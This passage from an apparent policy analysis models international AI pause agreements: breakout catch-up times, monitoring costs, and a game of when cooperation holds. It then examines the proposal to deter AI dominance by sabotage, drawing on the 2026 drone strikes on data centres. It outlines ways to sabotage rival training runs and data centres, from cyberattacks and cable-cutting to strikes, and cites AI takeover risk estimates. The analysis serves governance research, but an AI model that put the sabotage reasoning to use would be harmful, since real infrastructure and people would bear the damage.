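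A leader can also slow down instead of stopping. Diffusion falls to zero as the gap closes, so the leader stays ahead if it advances at least as fast as the follower could without copying. In the full version of Gan's model, where both countries' chip stocks grow and better AI speeds up research, the leader could stay ahead using less than 1 per cent of its computing power. But its lead would shrink to almost nothing, leaving it no time to respond to a surprise.

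The leader could gain time by protecting its methods or by restricting the follower's supply of chips. In the full model, halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9 months, and slowing the follower's own research by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5 months.

### Why the window shrinks while the gap stands still

If both countries pause, the gap between their best models stays the same, but both continue to build data centres. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research speed rises with the square root of computing power. The follower's own research could therefore go twice as fast after a one-year pause and four times as fast after two years.

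The simple formula captures most of the effect. Doubling a halves u from 3.9 to just under 2, which cuts the catch-up time from 12 months to 8.2. Doubling a again cuts it to 5.1 months. For the same two doublings, Gan's full model gives 8.6 and 5.7 months. Each doubling cuts the catch-up time by less than half because extra chips speed up only the follower's own research, while the rate of diffusion stays the same.

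A fixed standard for detection therefore becomes too slow as the pause continues. Suppose inspectors take ten months to find a secret program. That is soon enough to stop a follower that breaks out at the start of the pause from catching up with the leader, but a follower that breaks out a year later will overtake the leader more than a month before inspectors find the program.

The negotiators of the 2015 Iran deal avoided a similar problem by limiting centrifuges as well as enriched uranium. An agreement that froze chip stocks would likewise keep the catch-up time in Gan's model at 12 months. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique from July 2026, leans towards starting with a ban on new chips and chip factories while AI improves slowly through better methods. Forethought concedes that methods leak to covert projects more easily than chips do. But governments can add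 chips after a ban, and would find it very hard to destroy a stock they had already built up.

Whether the window shrinks also depends on which chips the cheat uses. In Gan's model, the secret program gets faster because the follower's whole stock is growing. A project with a fixed number of hidden chips would gain nothing from new data centres that inspectors were watching. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced so far might remain unaccounted for after a thorough effort to trace their owners. That hidden stock would not double every six months under an agreement that controlled new production. Gan's result therefore applies more to a government that misuses its declared data centres than to one with a secret site.

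### Strong enough to deter, cheap enough to accept

Whether an agreement can last also depends on how tempting a breakout is and how much monitoring costs. Gan models the choice as a game in which two governments each either pause or advance. Both face the same payoffs.

| Outcome for a country | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It advances while the other waits | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both advance | 1.0 |
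| It waits while the other advances | 0.6 |

Gan calculates these payoffs from assumed values. Surviving is worth 1, and control over the outcome is worth another 4, which the countries split equally unless one gets ahead. The chance of a catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, for example, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5.

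Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, no matter what the other does, so both advance and get 1.0, although each would get 2.5 if both waited. Monitoring can change this because if one country advances, the other may find out in time to restart its own program. The threat to restart is believable because the other country would then get 1.0 by advancing too and only 0.6 by continuing to wait.

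Let m be the strength of monitoring, measured as the average number of times a month that it would reveal a breakout. The chance that a breakout stays hidden for a response window of w months is then e^(−mw). Write B for the payoff from a successful breakout, C for cooperation and R for a race. A government will keep the agreement if

**e^(−mw) × B + (1 − e^(−mw)) × R ≤ C**

Each government also has to pay for the monitoring. If each unit costs k, it will accept the agreement only if m × k is no more than C − R, its gain from avoiding a race. Together the two conditions are

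**ln[(B − R) ÷ (C − R)] ÷ w ≤ m ≤ (C − R) ÷ k**

The left side is the weakest monitoring that deters a breakout, and the right side is the most monitoring a government will pay for. The conditions must hold for both countries.

In the example, the logarithm is ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5), or 0.383. Gan sets k at 27, so neither country will pay for more than 0.056 findings a month, or one every 18 months on average. The two limits meet when the response window is 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9 of the pause, and voluntary cooperation then ends.

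| Month of the pause | Catch-up time | Slowest average detection that still deters | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 31 months | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 27 months | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 19 months | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months | 0.70 |

At month 24, inspectors could still deter a breakout, but both countries would do better in a race, which has a payoff of 1.0. Even before then, good monitoring doesn't guarantee cooperation, because both countries will still advance if each expects the other to cheat.

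The next table shows the last month in which Gan finds voluntary cooperation possible. That date depends heavily on the cost of monitoring and on how quickly the leader can restart its program.

| Cost of monitoring | Leader restarts at once | Restart takes one month | Restart takes two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 31.8 | 30.6 | 25.4 |
| As in the example | 18.9 | 14.8 | 10.9 |
| Double | Never | Never | Never |

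The pause in the example lasts 36 months. A breakout begun after month 31.8 could not succeed before the pause ended, so halving the cost preserves cooperation for as long as the game applies. Doubling the cost prevents an agreement from the start.

### A deterrent that usually fails to catch the cheat

At the weakest level of monitoring that deters a breakout, an attempt would still have a 68 per cent chance of succeeding. In the model, the 32 per cent chance of getting caught is enough to deter a country because getting caught would drop it from 2.5 to 1.0, and that risk exactly cancels the possible gain. These percentages stay the same throughout the pause because monitoring becomes stronger as the window shrinks.

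This would not reassure a government that could not tolerate a rival's breakout. For a breakout at the start of the pause to have only a 10 per cent chance of success, monitoring would have to reveal it within about five months on average. At the price of monitoring in Gan's model, that would cost 5.2, more than three times what either country gains from the agreement. Even if both countries spent their whole gain on monitoring, a breakout on the first day would succeed 51 per cent of the time, so the chance of detecting it in time would be well below the IAEA's stricter standard of 90 per cent.

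Deterrence at this level also depends on both governments weighing the odds as Gan does. A leader who valued control more highly, or expected to lose power soon, might accept a 32 per cent risk of being caught. Gan further assumes that every finding is true and public. In practice, inspectors would sometimes be wrong, and a false alarm could restart the race that the agreement was meant to prevent.

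The agreement could last longer at the same price if cooperation were more valuable. Gan considers a term that commits both countries to the same verified amount of safety research. The follower's safety work then matches the leader's, which reduces the risk of catastrophe if both keep the agreement. In the example, voluntary cooperation then ends at month 25.5 instead of month 18.9.

### Near equals have less time

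Gan's main example has a clear leader and a follower that depends on copying. A follower with more computing power and stronger research of its own catches up sooner, even if it is still six months behind.

| Share of follower's progress from diffusion | Follower's own research speed, relative to the leader's | Catch-up time at the start | Last month of voluntary cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81% (main example) | 13% | 12.0 months | 18.9 |
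| 61% | 27% | 9.1 months | 8.0 |
| 41% | 42% | 7.6 months | 2.5 |
| None | 71% | 6.0 months | Never |
| None (equal computing power) | 100% | 4.4 months | Never |

Deterring a follower that has as much computing power as the leader takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. If monitoring cost half as much, the critical window would fall to 3.45 months. An agreement with this follower could then begin, though its window would soon shrink below this lower threshold too.

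If the countries' models are equally good, a country that secretly advances takes the lead at once. If any lead were decisive, no monitoring could deter cheating. Gan therefore asks how large a lead, in months of full-speed progress, would be decisive. If six months were enough, cooperation could never start. If it took nine months, cooperation could last until month 5.7, and if it took 12, until month 12.4.

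China may be closer to the middle rows of the table than to the first. By Gan's square-root rule, a follower whose own research is only 13 per cent as fast as the leader's would have 1.7 per cent of the leader's computing power. By Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart's figures, China has about 14 per cent as much AI computing capacity as the United States. Its research would then run at about 37 per cent of American speed, the catch-up time would be roughly eight months, and an agreement could last until about month four. The window would be longer if Chinese chips and software are less effective than this comparison assumes, which they may be. But the AI Futures Project's one-year estimate may also be too generous.

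The open research in Plan A would probably make the countries more alike, so by the time of the pause that Larsen and colleagues propose, the calculation for equals might fit better than the one for a leader and a follower.

### How much depends on the inputs

The target values for the calibration come from the AI Futures Project, which spent less than a week developing the proposals. They are judgments, and the group offered some only as an example. The targets include an 18-month takeoff, which is the time from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses top human experts, and a 75 per cent chance of AI takeover at full speed. The payoffs have even less support. Gan says that the values of survival and control are not based on evidence, and the other national values are also only illustrative.

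The definition of a successful breakout is also open to question. Suppose the follower breaks out on the first day and the leader waits for all 36 months. The follower passes the leader's frozen models after a year, but then has nothing left to copy. Its own research is so slow that the leader, after restarting on schedule, is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists, at month 39.6. If only finishing first matters, the follower's breakout fails and the leader does not need to respond within 12 months. Gan's game therefore applies only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself. That seems plausible when the lead lasts two years, since a government could use it for cyberattacks or coercion, but the model does not estimate that value.

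Gan also tested other inputs. The table includes changes to the leader's incentives because monitoring has to deter both the leader and the follower from cheating.

| Change to the main example | Last month of voluntary cooperation |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18 | 19.1 |
| The leader would win 55 per cent of control in a race instead of half | 10.8 |
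| The leader's own breakout also gets faster as chips accumulate | 12.4 |
| The game uses the scenario's own catastrophe risks | 10.4 |

With the scenario's own risks, an agreement is also impossible at the start. A race at that point would have an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, so the leader would rather let the follower get ahead than restart. The leader's threat to restart becomes believable only after 6.1 months, once safety research has made a race less dangerous. Voluntary cooperation is therefore possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, cooperation ends almost immediately, because both countries have much less to gain from avoiding a race.

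Gan's rate of chip growth looks too fast. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, or grows fourfold a year, but chip sales have recently grown 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI also sees weak evidence of a further slowdown. If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, doubling about every nine months, Gan's equations with the same lead and initial catch-up time give an end date of about month 26.

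Growth during Plan A's own pause would be slower still. According to figures Forethought quotes from the scenario's supplement, computing power would grow between 1.3-fold and twofold a year from 2034 to 2040. Voluntary cooperation could last for the whole five-year pause at 1.3-fold growth, but would end around month 34 at twofold growth. However, computing power would grow fastest earlier in Plan A, increasing about a hundredfold between 2030 and the start of 2033, so both countries would enter the pause with enormous stocks.

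Extra chips may also speed up research more than Gan assumes. Under the square-root rule, ten times the computing power makes research 3.2 times as fast. Forethought cites an AI Futures Project estimate that the same increase would make the takeoff about five times as fast. With this larger speedup and Gan's original rate of chip growth, cooperation would end around month 14.

The end date is therefore highly uncertain, but in the model, a country needs less time for a breakout each year if the stock of chips it can use grows and the gap it has to close stays the same. In every case Gan tested that began with a response window, the window was shorter after two years. An agreement with growing chip stocks would therefore need either a detection deadline that became stricter over time or a planned restart before inspectors could no longer meet the deadline. In the main example, detection and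 restart together could take up to 12 months at the beginning but would have to take less than 5.7 months after two years.

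## Sabotage as the response: Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In Gan's model, a country that discovers a breakout restarts its own AI programme but leaves the rival's running. Sabotage might stop or at least delay the rival. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that great powers have the means and the motive to sabotage one another's AI projects. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang now leads Meta's AI laboratory. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state that made a bid for AI dominance would expect its rivals to disable its project before it succeeded.

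The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power can still destroy the other after a first strike. That is a threat to retaliate, whereas MAIM is a threat to act first. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the work of designing their successors.

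MAIM can work only if rivals can see how far a project has got, the decisive step takes long enough to interrupt, and data centres stay vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja are fairly confident that all three conditions hold. They say that security at most AI companies is lax, a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence under most projections, and frontier data centres are too large and too hot to put underground easily.

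### How much warning each response needs

The proposed ladder of responses starts with covert sabotage and rises through open cyberattacks and physical strikes on data centres to wider hostilities that threaten things unrelated to AI. Delaney's review of the debate, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, adds that near the bottom of the ladder, a government could secretly hire criminals to cut a data centre's cables. At the top, it could explode a nuclear weapon high in the atmosphere, which would wreck electronics across a continent.

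Hendrycks and colleagues give no warning times. The table gives rough estimates of how long each response takes from detection to effect, including the government's decision and assuming everything is ready beforehand. It then shows the last day on which detection would be useful. The two projects are the earlier examples in which an experienced developer uses Colossus 2 for main runs of 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP.

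| Response | Time needed | 42-day project | 96-day project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | 1–2 weeks | Day 28–35 | Day 82–89 |
| Open cyberattack | 2–3 weeks | Day 21–28 | Day 75–82 |
| Strike on data centres | 2–6 weeks | Day 0–28 | Day 54–82 |
| Wider hostilities | 1–3 months | Day 12 at best | Day 6–66 |
| Restarting one's own programme | 1–2 months | Day 12 at best | Day 36–66 |
| Sanctions | 3–9 months | Too late | Day 6 at best |

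Preparing an act of sabotage can take far longer than carrying it out. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, took years to develop. Barnett and Scher worry that governments may be too slow to develop ways to sabotage AI projects.

Escalating one step at a time could also take longer than the 42 days available. Covert sabotage, then a cyberattack, then a strike would take 5 to 11 weeks in total. Only the fastest version would fit, and only if the buildup were detected in the first week. A government short of time would therefore have to give up one of the main benefits of gradual escalation, which is that it gives the other side a chance to back down.

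The early steps may not achieve much either, according to *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) by David Abecassis, a co-author of the draft treaty. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can go back to an earlier checkpoint. If a saboteur corrupts a run on day 10 and the team notices on day 14, the team loses four days plus the time needed to find the fault. Abecassis also notes that Stuxnet probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have. Destroying 11 per cent of the chips at Colossus 2 would lengthen a 20-day run to about 22 and a half days.

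A delay gives the attacker more time for the next step. Delaney suggests that sabotage could also do lasting damage to trust. If China hid malicious code in an American model, or merely said it had, the United States might not dare to use that model in its armed forces.

### Sanctions and chip blockades

Sanctions are too slow for either project in the table. When the United States left the Iran deal in 2018, it gave companies 90 or 180 days to end their business with Iran before penalties applied, even though it was reimposing sanctions it had used before. Sanctions also have to change a government's mind, which seems unlikely if that government thinks it is weeks away from a decisive lead.

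Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block a rival's supply of the best AI hardware for months or years, but the rival would keep the chips it already has. Suppose it has 100,000 H100e, would double that stock every seven months without a blockade, and can add new chips to a run as they arrive. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would then take about 200 days without a blockade and 290 days with one that starts on the first day, a delay of about three months. The same blockade would delay a run of 10²⁶ FLOP by about a day.

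Sanctions and blockades are better suited to a slow breakout. An owner with chips but no experience might need 13 to 22 months to break out, and either measure could make recruitment, construction and repairs harder for much of that time.

### Telling when a rival has gone too far

A large missile attack is an obvious trigger for nuclear retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that AI development has no such trigger. A country could approach superintelligence in small steps, none alarming enough to justify an attack, and might do some of the work in concealed data centres.

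Abecassis adds that a model trained to be better at programming will probably also be better at AI research, even if its developer didn't intend it. Developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and a foreign intelligence service would have to judge this from a distance. Anthropic has given different accounts of how much AI is speeding up its research, so a spy who obtained its internal reports might still not know whether a recursion was close.

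Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. The United States has never said how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down its power grid. The comparison is not very convincing, because everyone notices when a power grid fails, whereas a company can hand its research over to AI gradually and in private. Uncertainty about nuclear retaliation would also deter a saboteur. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China might risk nuclear war by hacking an American AI project.

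Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues say the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand them. Abecassis considers this circular because the threat has to be tied to a line that rivals cannot monitor without inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to start with espionage and move to formal verification later. That seems possible, but states would then have the worst information in the early years of MAIM, when misjudgments are most likely.

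### A last stage too fast to interrupt

Abecassis thinks a recursion might take only days or weeks, and calls waiting for one to begin "as late in the game as one could possibly react". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion lasting months to years would leave plenty of time. They add that if a recursion proves too fast, states could use the same inspections to enforce an earlier limit.

"Months" is not much reassurance by itself. If Plan A collapsed after computing power had grown tenfold, the race to superintelligence might take 2.4 months. That is enough time for a prepared strike if someone detects the race in its first month, but by the earlier estimates, informants and intelligence services could take weeks to months to detect it, or might never do so.

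Abecassis would set the limit earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, both of which take a long time and are visible to outsiders. Countries would then lose some of the benefits of advanced AI. It is also rather late to adopt this limit, because Colossus 2 and other large sites are already running. A government that adopted it now would have to threaten data centres that serve ordinary customers.

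### Drones against data centres

Since Hendrycks and colleagues made their proposal, two wars have provided evidence of how vulnerable data centres are. In early March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in retaliation for the American and Israeli attack. Another strike landed near a third site, in Bahrain, and damaged it. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported Amazon's warning that recovery would be "prolonged". The drones had damaged the buildings and cut power, and water from the fire-suppression systems caused further damage.

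Markovic (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* that six months later, Amazon gave up on recovering data that customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in one of its three zones in the Emirates. Amazon spreads each region over several zones so that the region can survive the loss of one, but the damage in Bahrain exceeded what this design could withstand. Amazon's next update on Bahrain is due in early 2027.

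The attacks show that a few drones can put a large data centre out of use for more than half a year. They are much weaker evidence about stopping a training run, because the sites provided general cloud services and there is no public evidence that anyone was training a frontier model there. Amazon also said that most customers had resumed work in other regions from backups or from data they could still copy (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*).

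An AI developer could do the same with its weights, since a missile that destroys one data centre would not affect copies in others. The attack would still destroy chips. Suppose a strike destroyed Colossus 2 halfway through a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, and the owner had saved the partly trained model elsewhere. With only 100,000 H100e left, the owner would need about 145 days to finish the run instead of 10. With a second site as large as the first, it might lose only the few days needed to free those chips. If the model was already dangerous, the strike would be too late, because a few surviving chips could run it.

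Ukraine's attacks on Russia in October 2026 are closer to what MAIM envisages. KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions* describes them as apparently aimed at Russia's plans to develop AI. According to Fortune's *'This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race'* (2026), drones hit five data centres in 11 days, three belonging to the technology company Yandex, one to Sberbank and one to the social network VKontakte. Yandex had practised for the loss of one of its six data centres but lost three in four days. Most experts expected repairs to take months or years.

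Russia is an unusually easy case, however. Yandex's supercomputers use Nvidia A100s, which the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* says Russia will struggle to replace. The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) adds that the industry was already short of chips and electricity. An American company could order replacements and might have several other sites to use in the meantime. The Council expects the strikes to have little effect on the global AI race, because Russia may be three to five years behind the leaders.

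Both sets of attacks also took place during wars. A government at peace would have to decide to start something close to a war, and Barnett and Scher call destroying data centres a dramatic escalation from current relations between the United States and China.

### Spreading out and digging in

The Emirates are revising plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in response to the attacks, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) describes the new plan as a network of smaller, hardened sites. Wildeford and Delaney had warned that dispersed training and fortified buildings could make sabotage unreliable.

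Hendrycks and Khoja reply that hardening a project takes so much time and money that it would slow the owner's research. It would also show rivals that the owner had hostile intentions, particularly if it refused to negotiate. The first argument is reasonable, since large training runs are harder to carry out across distant sites. But the Emirates are spreading out their data centres because Iran attacked two of them, so hardening is poor evidence that a country is making a bid for AI dominance.

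MAIM therefore depends on states leaving their data centres somewhat exposed. Delaney suggests that its supporters could build them in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and avoid the strongest cybersecurity so that rivals can see what is happening. Weaker security would also make the model weights easier to steal, and the thief could still use them after a strike on the original data centre.

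### The incentive to strike early

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND warned that states might attack too soon because of poor intelligence about a rival's progress. A short window makes this more likely. Suppose a government thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that its rival has begun a breakout. Its spies would report a real breakout 80 per cent of the time, but would also report one 10 per cent of the time when there was none.

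| Independent reports of a breakout | Probability that it is real |
|---|---|
| None yet | 5% |
| One | 30% |
| Two | 77% |
| Three | 96% |

If each report takes a month, a government with three months to spare can wait until it is almost certain. With one month, it has to act on a single report or lose the chance to stop a breakout, and seven out of ten attacks based on a single report would hit a project that was not a breakout. High stakes make restraint even harder. A government that thought a rival's success would be ten times as bad for it as attacking would want to attack at any probability of a breakout above 10 per cent, provided it expected the attack to work.

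Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs could lead to early attacks, and that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war. They blame these dangers on the race to superintelligence and argue that agreed escalation ladders, regular talks and inspections would reduce them. They are probably right about talks and inspections, but a state can threaten sabotage without agreeing to either, and the threat alone doesn't give anyone better evidence or more time.

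Delaney roughly estimates how likely MAIM is to work. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60 per cent chance that, if so, its attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplying these gives about 25 per cent, which Delaney presents as the chance of a delay of six months or more. By his own definitions, however, that delay requires only the first two steps, so its probability is 42 per cent, and 25 per cent is the chance that the United States also backs down.

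Other researchers at RAND would rather reduce the pressure to attack. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want to make the AI industry and the systems around it more resilient, an idea they take from the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. A government that expected to survive a rival's temporary lead could wait for a second or third report before attacking. But the more resilient data centres become, the less a threat to sabotage them deters, so a country would find it hard to rely on both approaches at once.
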